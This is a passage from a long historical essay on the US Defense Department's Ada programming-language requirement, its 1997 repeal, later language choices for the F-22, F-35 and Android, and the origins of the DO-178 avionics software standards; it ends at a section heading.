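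Another problem is that the correction could go either way, depending on whose line counts one trusts. Jones published average line counts per function point, a measure of how much a program does, based on counts of things like its inputs and outputs. His averages were 71 lines for Ada, 128 for C and 53 for C++, which make Ada far more compact than C, the opposite of what Zeigler found. Applying them to Zeigler's defect rates raises Ada's advantage to about 12 times instead of lowering it to 5.9. A feature is not a function point, and Jones's own range for C runs from 60 to 170 lines, so neither answer is clearly right.

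For the same reason, Jones's telecommunications figures provide almost no evidence about Ada. Dividing his cost per function point by his lines per function point gives about $25 a line for Ada, $23 for C and $22 for C++. His defect figures work out to between 2.3 and 2.6 per thousand lines for all three. The differences between languages in his data therefore come almost entirely from how many lines per function point he assigns to each. The Council noticed this and found his result on defects very different from those of the other studies.

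Reifer's figures look good for Ada, especially in weapons. Ada's advantage over C holds under any plausible correction, but its advantage over C++ is less certain. In military information systems, Ada had 3 defects per thousand lines and C++ had 4, but when converted to function points using Jones's averages, both had about 212 defects per thousand function points. Reifer was a former director of the Ada Joint Program Office, and outsiders could not examine his data. That doesn't make his figures wrong, but it meant they could not be checked independently.

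The NASA laboratory is the most instructive case because some of its programmers changed their methods but not their language. Its first Ada projects were much cheaper and faster than its FORTRAN projects. The researchers traced this to the Ada teams designing components that they could reuse. FORTRAN teams then adopted the same approach and made comparable gains. The computer scientist Fred Brooks had roughly predicted this in 1986, when he wrote that Ada's greatest contribution would be to make organisations train their programmers in modern design.

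Defect rates followed a different pattern. From 1988 to 1994 the rate in Ada stayed below half the rate in FORTRAN, so something other than design training probably kept it low, and the compiler's checks are an obvious candidate. A follow-up study in 1995 also found that equivalent functions cost 40 percent less in Ada than in FORTRAN. It credited Ada's generics, which let a programmer write a component once and have the compiler adapt it to different types of data, whereas FORTRAN programmers had to repeat the code. However, these programs were not embedded in equipment and had no split-second deadlines, unlike most weapons software.

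Boeing's experience is the main evidence on the other side. Software on its 757 and 767 was written in many languages, which made standards hard to apply. No defence rule covered its airliners, but in 1985 Boeing set out to choose a preferred language, and it picked Ada after consulting its suppliers, who wrote most of the software. Boeing and the suppliers spent several years preparing together, and Boeing drew up a restricted version of Ada for safety-critical uses. On the 777, 60 percent of the systems and 70 percent of the lines of code were in Ada, and most of the other new code was in C.

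Leonard Tripp of Boeing told the Council that the company had found no correlation between a system's programming language and the number of problems in it. Skilled users with mature tools became modestly more productive. Others struggled with compiler faults, and Boeing had underestimated how much retraining people would need.

The letter is short and gives no figures for the problems, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Still, Boeing had nothing to gain from playing down a language it had chosen and planned to keep. Every supplier had to satisfy the FAA, whatever language it used, and the checking this required may have evened out the results. Or the suppliers who stayed with C may have been the ones who used it well.

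NASA and Zeigler both concluded that other factors mattered more than the language. Zeigler listed architecture, testing, management and programmer skill. NASA's list included reuse and code reading, in which people other than the author check the source code for errors. So having someone read the code apparently improved quality more than writing it in a language designed to be readable, though each should make the other more effective.

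The Council acknowledged weaknesses in the rest of the data. Contractors and consultants kept most of it private, and counted lines, effort and defects by different rules. Projects that had gone badly may not have reported. The Department had much more data on Ada than on C or C++, so a fair comparison was often impossible, and no independent expert had rigorously reviewed any of the studies. Eight years after GAO asked for evidence, the Council still had to rely partly on anecdotes and the judgement of its own members, two of whom came from firms that sold Ada products.

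On this basis the Council accepted that Ada programs had fewer defects and were more reliable. It considered the evidence on cost too weak to stand alone, though it thought Ada probably saved money in custom software for weapons. The conclusion about defects seems about right for comparisons with C and FORTRAN, where most of the studies agree and there is a known mechanism, but the size of the advantage is unknown. None of the studies tested whether a second firm could take over a program from the first, which was what David Fisher had wanted most in 1976.

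### Keep it for weapons, or drop it

The National Research Council released its report in November 1996 and published it as a book the following year. It advised the Department of Defense to keep requiring Ada, but only for "warfighting" software, meaning software for weapons control, electronic warfare, real-time surveillance and battle management. To qualify, a component had to do something for which there was little commercial software or expertise, and had to be more reliable or faster than commercial products. In Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use*, the committee's chairman, Barry Boehm, explains that logistics and similar programs failed the test because the best solution there was to glue commercial products together, and "Ada does not give you an advantage there".

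The Council also wanted the rule to apply separately to each part of a system. A warfighting component that was critical or had more than 10,000 lines of code would have to be 95 percent Ada. The committee admitted that it had chosen both numbers by judgement. A review of the whole software plan would replace the separate waiver procedure. It would consider the language together with the architecture, budget and schedule, and officials closer to the project would approve exceptions.

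The Aerospace Industries Association, a contractors' group, told the Council that its members had all benefited from Ada, but it still wanted the rule abolished so that developers could choose their own languages. The Council replied that the Department bought systems one at a time and judged each mostly on price, so a bidder could win with something cheap and fragile, and the Department's staff often lacked the expertise to reject it.

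That was a fair point, but it also applied to the Council's own proposal. Reviewing a whole software plan takes more expertise than reviewing a waiver, and the Department was no more likely to have it.

The Department was planning to cut its funding for Ada from $10 million in 1994 to almost nothing by 1998. The Council thought this was incompatible with any Ada requirement and said the Department should either spend about $15 million a year on the language or drop the requirement entirely. More than half the money would go to tools for warfighting software. The rest would pay for things like college courses, interfaces to commercial products and, at last, a proper collection of data on languages, at $1 million a year.

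The committee's justification took a few lines of arithmetic:

1. The Department had 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons, and would change at least 8 percent, or 4 million lines, every year.
2. At $40 a line, that would cost $160 million a year.
3. The investment would give programmers better tools and more experience. The committee assumed that each would save 8 percent, which was cautious, since most cost models put the saving at 10 to 12 percent.
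4. Taking 8 percent off twice leaves about $135 million, so the Department would save $25 million a year for an outlay of $15 million.

The result depends mostly on the third step, which is an assumption about what the money would achieve. If only the tools improved, the saving would be about $13 million and the investment would lose money. But the committee deliberately chose low figures throughout. It believed that changing a line of weapons software actually cost at least $75, and at that price better tools alone would save $24 million. It also left out all new Ada software. The case is reasonable if $15 million a year could improve an entire industry's tools and training that much.

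### The other rule, for records

The Department had a separate rule for traceability. DOD-STD-2167A, a military software development standard from February 1988, required contractors to document how system requirements passed down into software requirements and then into units of the design, and which test cases covered them. Contractors could satisfy it in any programming language.

The tracing requirement in 2167A came under pressure before the Ada rule did. In June 1994 the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, ordered the services to specify how a product should perform and to stop dictating how contractors should make it. They were to prefer commercial standards, and a programme generally needed a waiver to impose a military one. That December the Department replaced 2167A with another military standard, MIL-STD-498, which kept the tracing requirement. The Department intended it only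 as a stopgap and cancelled it in 1998 in favour of a commercial standard. The Ada rule stayed in force for almost three years after Perry's order, so during that time a project manager might need one waiver to impose a military standard and another to use a language other than Ada.

The trade reporter Keller found that many in industry took Perry's preference for off-the-shelf products as licence to scrap their Ada programmes, though his order did not obviously threaten Ada, which was by then an international standard with commercial vendors. Several of the Department's representatives told the Council that the reforms favoured performance requirements over military specifications. The Council saw this as a possible argument for having no Ada rule.

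Ken Garlington, who worked on fighter aircraft at Lockheed Martin, saw the two rules as answers to one problem. In Harbaugh's thread, another reader had suggested making contractors pay for errors and maintenance, so that they would choose good languages in their own interest. Garlington replied that nobody had worked out how to do this. The Department certifies software as correct when it accepts it, and often gives the maintenance to somebody else, so the original contractor can hardly be liable for either. The Department instead required common methods, such as Ada and the 2167 standard. He predicted that without them purchase prices would fall, the Department would do less maintenance, and the change would "look good" because nobody could easily measure the cost of the skipped maintenance.

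### Paige's memo

Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary of defense for command, control, communications and intelligence, had commissioned the Council's report. In an e-mail dated 27 February 1997, which Harbaugh posted but warned he could not vouch for, Paige praised the report and accepted every recommendation except the main one. He wanted to drop the Ada requirement for all systems, including weapons, but keep supporting Ada as the preferred language. He also backed the $15 million.

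He reasoned that engineers resented being told what to use and would be more likely to see Ada's merits if the Department only recommended it. Dropping the rule would remove what he called the "lone contentious point of resentment", and he trusted that a required software engineering plan would still lead projects to sensible choices. A Pentagon spokeswoman gave Keller the same explanation.

The order followed on 29 April 1997. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, Paige (1997) directed his staff to remove the Ada requirement from the Department's policy and told projects that they no longer needed a waiver to use another language. Brown (1997), an official in Paige's organisation, confirmed in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo* that the order took effect as soon as Paige signed it.

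The memo was weaker than the plan he had set out in February. Ada was no longer the preferred language, only "one of the languages considered". The February plan had made a review of the software plan compulsory, but under the memo officials "may" review a project's choice. *Ada Waivers No Longer Required by US DoD* (Kempe, 1997) lists the factors that projects were supposed to weigh. They include long-term maintenance, but also development cost, schedule and staffing, which affect a manager much sooner. Kempe, who edited an Ada website, suspected that another factor, the use of code generators, was an escape clause.

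Ada vendors were divided over dropping the rule. Ralph Crafts of OC Systems told Keller that the Department was heading back to the "software anarchy" of the 1970s. He also said that removing the rule would change nothing because nobody had enforced it, which is hard to reconcile with his first complaint. A vice president at Rational, the largest Ada vendor, thought the language might benefit from losing the hostility that came with the rule.

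Dewar agreed with Paige about the resentment. He also pointed out that the Council's narrower rule, by requiring Ada only for weapons, would suggest that it was unsuitable for anything else. But he wanted the preference for Ada to have consequences, for example by making the Department favour computers that came with good Ada compilers. The director of a large defence project had recently contacted him, looking for a program to translate Ada into C++. The team wanted to stay with Ada, but the general in charge insisted on C++, and the rule had not protected them.

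Dave Wood, of another compiler firm, Aonix, proposed giving contractors who offered Ada a 20 percent advantage in bidding. He argued that if the Department believed Ada saved money in the long run, it should be willing to pay for it at the start, and if it did not, it had no reason to prefer the language. Both men were selling Ada compilers, but Wood's proposal, unlike the old rule or the new policy, would have made the Department pay for a benefit that it would receive itself.

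Another participant, Charles Sampson, asked where Paige got the authority to drop a rule that Congress had put into law. The memo cites the Department's directive, not the statute. The statute left him some room, since it applied only where Ada was cost-effective and allowed officials to grant exemptions. Paige had in effect reversed the Air Force's 1991 presumption, so a project no longer had to show why Ada was the wrong choice.

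### The Ada office closes

The Department also requested no money for the Ada Joint Program Office in its fiscal 1998 budget, and the Senate Armed Services Committee pointed out that the Council had recommended $15 million. Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* reported that the office, which had been running on about $4 million a year, would close in late September 1998.

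Anthony Valletta, who was acting in Paige's old post, told Congress that February that Ada was "a commercial success" with a robust community of vendors and users that did not depend on government projects. Little more than a year earlier, the Council had concluded that the same market could not sustain the language for weapons without the Department's help. Valletta also put all languages on an equal footing, leaving none of the preference Paige had promised in his e-mail.

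The Ada Resource Association, a group of companies that sold Ada compilers and tools, took over the office's duties, including the programme for validating compilers. The vendors therefore ran the scheme that tested their own products. Lieutenant Colonel Drew Hamilton, who had run the office for the first half of 1997, thought the vendors were ill-equipped to settle the disputes that would come up.

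## 1998 to 2026: what happened to language choice without the rule

Lockheed Martin led the work on the F-22 under the Ada rule and on the F-35 after it. The F-22's software dates back to the 1980s. About 80 percent of it was in Ada, according to StrategyPage's *Murphy's Law* (2004), a column on a military news site. Garlington posted figures of 275,000 lines for the first flight, with another 1,450,000 to follow. The F-35 has more than 10 million lines, and Military & Aerospace Electronics (2013) describes them as largely C and C++, with some Ada code from the F-22.

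Early plans for the F-35 still included Ada. *Lockheed Martin Chooses Green Hills Ada for Joint Strike Fighter* (Dennison, 2000) is a newsgroup discussion of a compiler vendor's press release announcing the sale. Eighteen months later, when Lockheed Martin had won the contract, Riehle (2001) asked in *Joint Strike Fighter* whether the plan to use Ada still held. The reply was that it had probably never got very far and that the code would be in C++. These are newsgroup posts, but they are consistent with the aircraft that Lockheed Martin went on to build.

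*C++ in safety-critical applications* (Stroustrup and Carroll, 2006) gives the company's criteria for choosing a language. It had to suit an object-oriented design, have tools for the latest hardware and attract "bright, young, ambitious engineers". Stroustrup created C++ and Carroll worked for Lockheed Martin, so neither was neutral. Still, the criteria are believable, because tools and recruits depend mostly on how many other people use a language, and by 2001 far more people used C++ than Ada.

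It is much harder to say whether the choice of language harmed the aircraft. The F-22 had serious software trouble, which StrategyPage blames partly on a shortage of good Ada programmers and partly on computers that became obsolete and forced rewrites. Trimble reports in *Avionics snags add to reliability problems, while GAO warns of cost overruns* that Intel was phasing out the F-22's processor, and that GAO warned that replacing it could cost more than $300 million in one-off development. Auditors have also criticised the F-35's software for years as late and unstable. In July 2023 the Department of Defense stopped accepting new F-35s because the software for an upgraded set of computers was not ready, and it resumed a year later with an incomplete version.

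The F-35 has about six times as much software as the F-22, and that software does more, so comparing the two aircraft's problems provides little evidence about Ada and C++. The switch to C++ does show which language a major contractor preferred once it had the choice.

### Rules in place of a compiler

Lockheed Martin let its programmers use only part of C++. Its *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) contains more than 200 rules, based largely on guidelines that the car industry wrote for C. It cites no Ada document, but many of its rules address mistakes that Ada's designers also had in mind.

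Some of the rules are meant to make code easier to read. Two names may not differ only by having the letter O in place of the digit 0, and a programmer may not end a number with a lower-case l, because 64l looks like 641. No function may be longer than 200 lines. Lockheed Martin also recommends, but does not require, that comments explain the purpose of every line of executable code, though one comment may cover several lines.

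Another rule on comments affects traceability by forbidding references to sources outside the file, such as a paragraph in another document, so that a comment needs to change only when its own file does. This seems to exclude a note like "requirement 42" beside a line of code. The rule may well make the code easier to maintain, but links to requirements then have to go into a separate record, where programmers won't see them while editing.

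The rules against errors match Ada's compiler only in part:

| Mistake | In Ada | Under the F-35 rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing feet with metres | The compiler rejects it if the programmer has declared separate types | The compiler accepts it unless the programmer has built separate classes, which the rules on types do not require |
| Asking for the eleventh item of ten | The program raises an exception | Programmers must use a special Array class between components and provide run-time checks |
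| Losing information when converting a number | The compiler rejects most conversions that the programmer has not written out | A rule bans unwritten conversions that may lose information, and a tool or reviewer has to find them |
| Using a variable before it has a value | The language generally allows it, though a compiler may warn | A rule bans it, with a few exceptions |

The example of feet and metres shows the limits of the method. The F-35 rules tell programmers to define their own names for the basic number types with `typedef`, so that each type takes up the same space on every computer. As in the earlier C example, these names don't stop a programmer from mixing feet with metres.

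The F-35 rules also ban C++ exceptions, because the tools for them were not good enough in 2005. An Ada compiler inserts range checks automatically, but an F-35 programmer has to provide the check, report any failure without an exception, and rely on whoever wrote the calling code to look at the report.

The F-35 rules are stricter than Ada in other places. Ada allows software to request or release general-purpose memory after it has started up, but the F-35 rules forbid this because doing it repeatedly can cause unpredictable delays.

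The document divides its rules into "should", "will" and "shall" rules, and only "shall" rules need verification, by a tool or a person. Programmers must follow "will" rules, but nobody has to verify that they did. The document reserves this category for matters unrelated to safety, such as naming, yet it includes the ban on pointer arithmetic, in which a program calculates a memory address and may get it wrong.

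Perforce's *Joint Strike Firefighter (JSF) C++ Coding Standards 2005*, a datasheet for a tool that detects violations of the standard, lists 233 rules. It classes 29 as impossible to enforce by analysing the code, and the tool checks 139 of the remaining 204. Other tools or human reviewers must check the other 94, about two in five. The Defense Department's own 1978 requirements for a programming language had banned any restriction that a compiler could not enforce.

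Lockheed Martin handled exceptions better than the Department had. Under the F-35 procedure, a developer who wants to break a "shall" rule needs approval from the software engineering lead and the software product manager, who can judge the request. An Ada waiver went to a senior official who might know nothing about the code. The F-35 developer also has to record the deviation in the file that contains it, where later readers will find it.

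*Software Safety, and Related Language Considerations*, a 2011 Ada conference paper, argues that the safe subsets of C and C++ are attempts to match the safety of full Ada and generally fail. This is largely right as a comparison of language features, but it doesn't show how much the difference matters to a team that follows its coding rules and tests thoroughly.

### A niche that survived

The National Research Council had warned that without government support Ada would become a "second-tier, niche language" like the older military languages JOVIAL and CMS-2. Its committee had labelled a possible budget of $2 million a year "barely sustaining". The Department planned no funding for 1998. Hamilton and Pape (2017), in *Ada*, recall well-founded rumours that the Defense Information Systems Agency meant to end its support for the Ada office's work.

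The prediction was about half right. Ada did become a niche language. The number of compiler vendors fell to a handful, including AdaCore, Green Hills, DDC-I and PTC. PTC ended up with the compilers of both Rational and Aonix. Few universities teach Ada, and few programmers outside aerospace, defence and transport have used it.

But Ada did not decay as the older military languages had. Its users and vendors produced new versions in 2005, 2012 and 2022. The 2012 version lets programmers state the conditions that must hold before and after a piece of code runs, and have the program check them. Engineers still use Ada in military and civil aircraft, air traffic control, railway signalling and satellites. These systems stay in service for decades, so their owners have reason to keep paying for compilers.

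Ada survived after 1998 partly because the government had spent about two decades creating a market for it. The Department of Defense had paid New York University to develop the free compiler on which AdaCore built its business. The rule had also left 50 million lines of Ada in weapons, and somebody had to maintain that code. Nobody can tell whether Ada would have lasted without that start.

The Council was also right about who would bear the cost of tools. In the mid-1980s, most hardware makers made sure that an Ada compiler existed for their machines. By 1996, the Council found, this burden had moved to the contractor on each project. It warned that leaving support to individual projects would be wasteful and would give them a strong reason to avoid Ada. A contractor in Lockheed Martin's position in 2001 would have had to count the cost of Ada tools, whereas C++ tools already existed.

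### Proving the checks in advance

SPARK is a subset of Ada that leaves out or restricts features that are hard to analyse. Its proof tool tries to show mathematically that certain errors cannot occur, and can find before flight many of the errors that Ada's range checks catch only in flight.

Suppose that heights are now whole numbers of feet:

```
type Feet is range 0 .. 60_000;

procedure Climb (Height : in out Feet; Step : in Feet)
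  with Pre  => Height <= 60_000 - Step,
       Post => Height = Height'Old + Step;
```

`Climb` adds a step to the current height. In ordinary Ada, adding 2,000 feet to 59,000 would raise an exception during the flight. The line marked `Pre` is a precondition, which must be true whenever another part of the program calls `Climb`. `Post` describes the result, and `Height'Old` is the height beforehand.

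The SPARK tool assumes the precondition is true and checks whether the instructions inside `Climb` can ever exceed the limit. It proves that they can't, but without the precondition it would report that it could not prove the addition safe. It then tries to prove that the precondition holds at every call to `Climb`. If one caller passes on an unchecked sensor reading, the proof fails at that line, and the programmer has to add a test before the call.

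A successful proof covers every possible input, which testing can do only for the smallest programs. But it covers only what the programmers wrote down. If the aircraft's real ceiling is 50,000 feet and they wrote down a different figure, the tool can still prove that the software respects the wrong limit. Proof also takes effort, so many teams use it only to rule out run-time errors and rely on tests for the rest.

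The chip maker Nvidia adopted SPARK though no rule required it. In 2018 its security engineers were looking for an alternative to C for firmware, the low-level software built into a device. They worried that testing could never show that a program was secure, because an attacker will look for the input that nobody tried. A small team with no background in SPARK rewrote two security-sensitive programs from C in about three months. By the company's account, the new versions ran about as fast as the C versions, and the savings in verification made up for the training. Nvidia later trained dozens more developers and shipped SPARK code in its products.

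Nvidia's account comes through AdaCore, which sells the tools, and no defect rates have been published with it. Still, Nvidia chose the language on its merits, as Paige had hoped in 1997 that contractors would. It had strong reasons to, because a flaw in firmware can be expensive or impossible to correct after the chips are sold, and customers would blame Nvidia. Nvidia also used SPARK only in the small part of its software where a flaw would do the most damage.

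### Memory errors and official advice

The US government shared Nvidia's worry about attackers, and this brought it back to the subject of programming languages, this time because of memory errors. A program reserves stretches of the computer's memory for its data. Suppose an image file is labelled as containing 1,000 bytes, so the program reserves room for 1,000, but the file really contains 1,200. A C program that doesn't check the length copies all of them, and the last 200 overwrite whatever was stored next. The program may crash. If an attacker has chosen those 200 bytes carefully, it may instead run the attacker's instructions.

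Programs can also go wrong by using memory they have already released. C and C++ mostly leave it to the programmer to avoid both mistakes. Memory-safe languages prevent them by default, through run-time checks, compiler restrictions or both. Java and Python have done this for decades, but they give the programmer less control over the machine. Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, was designed to compete with C++ on speed and control. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use the memory after its release.

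The official documents followed one another quickly:

- In November 2022 the National Security Agency (NSA) advised organisations to move from C and C++ to memory-safe languages where possible. Its revised list of 2023 included Ada.
- In December 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from allied countries, urged software makers to publish "memory safe roadmaps", plans for how they would get rid of these errors.
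- In February 2024 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director made the case for memory-safe languages to industry at large.
- In October 2024 CISA and the FBI called it dangerous to start new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a safer language was readily available. They asked makers of existing products to publish a roadmap by 1 January 2026.
- In June 2025 the NSA and CISA issued further guidance on how to adopt such languages gradually.

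The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so part of the institution that had dropped the Ada requirement was recommending Ada again, as one of several languages. None of these documents binds software makers, as the agencies acknowledged. Their request also differed from the old rule, since a firm could publish a roadmap and keep writing C++ for years as long as it had a plan for the riskiest parts.

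The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 does bind sellers. Its main duties apply from December 2027, when makers of digital products will have to deal with security flaws for years after the sale or risk large fines. Like aviation's regulators, the European Union sets requirements for the product and leaves the method, including the choice of programming language, to the maker.

### What Google measured

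The best evidence about voluntary change comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Memory errors had been the largest source of its security flaws since the first release, according to the Android Open Source Project. Google began writing new low-level parts of Android in Rust and left most of the old C and C++ code alone. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android flaws has fallen from more than 70 percent to less than 20 percent (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

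Vander Stoep also reports that Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and corrected it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The ratio is 5,000, though Google claims only a reduction of "more than 1000x".

A rate based on a single error is imprecise. The Rust code is also newer, and attackers have had many years to find flaws in the C and C++. But even if researchers eventually found fifty such flaws in the same Rust code, its rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the rate for C and C++.

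The one near miss was a buffer overflow, the kind of error in the image example, in a library for decoding images. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as `unsafe` so that they can do things the compiler cannot check, such as controlling hardware. About 4 percent of Android's Rust is in such blocks, and the error was in one of them. If only those 200,000 or so lines are counted, the rate is 5 per million, which is still 200 times lower than for C and C++. Google had also kept its older defences. Android's memory allocator, which hands out memory to programs, leaves guard areas around large blocks of memory, and these would have turned an attack into a crash.

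Google also found that Rust made the work quicker. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. Developers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Presumably reviewers have less to look for when the compiler has already excluded a whole class of errors. But Google did not assign languages to teams at random, and teams may have used Rust for newer components that were easier to change. Vander Stoep compared changes by Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The figures also come from Google itself, which wants the project to succeed.

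Even so, the switch was slow. Android's developers added far more C++ than Rust until 2023, and only in 2025 did they add slightly more Rust than C++. By then the harm had been obvious for over a decade. Google could have used Ada, which had range checks and a free compiler all along, but it waited for a language that worked with its existing C++ and that its programmers wanted to learn. Xerox had rejected Ada in the 1990s for much the same reasons.

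So the Android results support the view that firms will adopt a safer language once it has good tools and they bear the cost of failure, at least for firms like Google. Google writes Android's core and has to patch it for years, so it saves money when the code has fewer flaws, even though phone owners suffer most of the harm from an attack. Nvidia was in a similar position with its firmware. Lockheed Martin was not, since the Defense Department pays for much of the F-35's later maintenance. Lockheed's published reasons for choosing C++ concerned design, tools and recruitment.

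## 1982 to 1992: how aviation came to link requirements, code and tests

In September 1982, nine months before the Defense Department announced its first Ada policy, the FAA issued a circular about a new document called DO-178. Manufacturers had begun to build flight equipment around microcomputers, and the FAA needed an agreed way to judge the programs inside. Its regulations limited how often a dangerous failure could happen. Engineers could check a pump against this limit by running many pumps and counting the failures, but they could not do the same for a program.

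### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's guidance takes "extremely improbable", the regulations' limit for the worst failures, to mean that nobody expects the failure during the whole working life of all the aircraft of one type. It also suggests a figure, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, as an aid to engineers' judgement. Rushby gives a derivation:

1. Suppose a type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they fly 9.9 million hours, or about 10 million.
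2. Each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways. That makes 100 failure conditions.
3. If none of them is to happen in the life of the fleet, all 100 together must occur less than once in 10 million hours.
4. If they share that allowance equally, each may occur once in a billion hours.

If all 100 failure conditions occurred at the maximum allowed rate, the fleet would average one catastrophe in its lifetime, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one. The assumed fleet is small by today's standards, since manufacturers now build some types by the thousand. By the same arithmetic, 5,000 such aircraft would average about fifty catastrophes. Airlines have far fewer accidents than that, so most failure conditions must be much rarer than the limit, or there must be far fewer of them than the derivation assumes.

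European regulators reach the same figure from accident records. Before aircraft relied heavily on software, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among 100 failure conditions gives each a rate of one in a billion per flight hour. Rushby notes that the European guidance now justifies the number mainly on the grounds that it is commonly accepted.

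Testing cannot show that a program meets this limit. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a laboratory running a thousand copies of a flight computer side by side would need 114 years. A program that fails once in a billion hours on average has a 37 percent chance of running that long without failing, so even a perfect result would be weak evidence. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take three billion hours of testing, while the whole fleet in Rushby's example flies only 10 million hours before it retires. The test conditions would also have to resemble real flights, and any change to the program would put the result in doubt.

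Engineers also cannot reach the target by adding spare computers, as they do with pumps. If two pumps each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But two computers running the same program contain the same mistakes and are likely to fail together when the same unusual input arrives. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide by staff of NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins, makes the general point that statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for software.

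Regulators therefore looked at how developers produced the software. *DO-178C* (Brosgol and Comar, 2010), a presentation by two staff of the Ada vendor AdaCore, quotes two views of this choice. Gérard Ladier of Airbus defended it with "you can't deliver clean water in a dirty pipe". Rushby was more critical: "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried."

### Three issues in ten years

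In 1980, RTCA formed a committee on digital avionics software and EUROCAE started on recommendations of its own. The two bodies then agreed on common guidance, which RTCA published as DO-178 in January 1982, according to *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, a presentation by a Boeing engineer (Elliott, 2011). Most accounts also date it to 1982, but the date is November 1981 in the FAA's circular and 1981 in RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*.

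The first DO-178 was a set of good practices that manufacturers and regulators could use as a starting point for discussion. It classed software as critical, essential or non-essential. Applicants had to meet its intent, but it contained no specific objectives, did not cover the development process, and did not make clear which documents a regulator would want to see. Elliott says manufacturers and regulators soon agreed it needed revising.

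RTCA published DO-178A in March 1985, with much stricter requirements for the development process and its documentation. The FAA switched to it in 1986 with the circular *Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics Document RTCA/DO-178A*. By then, many companies were entering the business of avionics with software for the first time, and they did not know how to satisfy the new document. Elliott reports that entire projects failed because applicants and authorities misunderstood each other, and that the answer a company got depended on its region.

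DO-178A called for structural testing, which uses tests written by looking at the code. But it did not define what kind was acceptable or how much each class of software needed, as RTCA later admitted in a clarification quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues. A company could do what it thought reasonable and learn near the end of the project that its regional office wanted something else.

RTCA and EUROCAE began another revision in 1989. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, call the result, DO-178B, a complete rewrite. It replaced the three classes of software with five levels and listed the objectives for each level in tables in an annex. RTCA approved DO-178B on 1 December 1992, and it remained the current version until DO-178C replaced it.

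The foreword of DO-178B, formally titled *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (RTCA, 1992), explains that the committees worked by consensus, and a page after it contains only a dictionary definition of the word. The firms that would have to follow the document had therefore helped write it and agreed to its contents. The Defense Department had consulted contractors about the design of Ada but issued the Ada directives on its own authority.

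RTCA also states in the foreword that its findings are recommendations, which become government policy only if an agency with legal authority adopts them. The FAA accepted DO-178B, and later DO-178C, as one means of compliance among others. According to Brosgol and Comar, the document leaves open the programming language, the design method, the training of staff and the format of the records.

### Levels, objectives and reviewers

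Engineers have to analyse the aircraft before anyone applies DO-178B. They work out what could happen if each function failed or did something unintended, and the worst outcome sets the software level.

| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Limit for such a failure, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Code that the tests must exercise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
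| A | Prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion | 66 | 25 | Each condition in each decision |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | One in 10 million | 65 | 14 | Each decision, both ways |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries | One in 100,000 | 57 | 2 | Each statement |
| D | Some inconvenience | No figure | 28 | 2 | None |
| E | None | No figure | 0 | 0 | None |

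In Elliott's examples, a fuel system that starves the engines belongs at Level A, a fire-monitoring system that releases suppression gas into the cabin when there is no fire belongs at Level C, and losing a database of navigation aids and having to change route belongs at Level D.

An objective is a short statement that someone has to show to be true, such as "source code complies with low-level requirements". Level A has only one more objective than Level B, but the two levels differ more in who does the checking. Some objectives require independence, which means that someone outside the development team has to show that they are satisfied. The figures in Brosgol and Comar add up to 25 such objectives at Level A and 14 at Level B. At both levels, for example, someone other than the programmer has to confirm that the code meets its low-level requirements, while at Level C the programmer may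 do it.

The largest gap is between Levels C and D. Level D has no objectives for checking source code, so nobody has to confirm that the code traces to requirements. The objective closest to requiring readable code, that source code be verifiable, applies only at Levels A and B.

Rushby points out that the limits in the third column concern how often something fails, while the objectives concern whether the software is correct. Developers of Level A software collect more evidence of correctness, but nobody has shown that meeting 66 objectives limits failures to one in a billion hours, or that meeting 57 limits them to one in 100,000. Some researchers argue that extra checking makes it more likely that the software contains no dangerous faults. That is plausible, but the numbers in the table don't follow from it.

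In *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, Holloway explains how correctness is supposed to lead to safety, which the guidelines imply but do not state. If the requirements include everything needed for safety, software that meets them is safe. Other documents cover the analysis meant to ensure that the requirements are complete in this sense.

Checking whether a manufacturer has met the objectives takes a lot of work. Leslie Johnson, in a practitioner's account of DO-178B, says that every document, review, analysis and test must come with evidence that somebody examined it for accuracy and completeness, usually a checklist the company archives. European authorities charge manufacturers for checking these records, but the FAA does not. It leaves much of the checking to designated engineering representatives, whom it approves but who usually work for the manufacturer.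 These representatives review a project at set stages, so they can object before the software is finished.

Rushby admits that this may look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but argues that an insider knows the system better than a visitor would and that the arrangement puts many more people to work on checking. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither removes the conflict of interest. Delegation of this kind drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. In 2003, more than a decade after DO-178B appeared, the FAA issued its *Software Approval Guidelines*, a 108-page order on how the representatives and FAA field offices should apply the standard.

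### One interlock, from requirement to test

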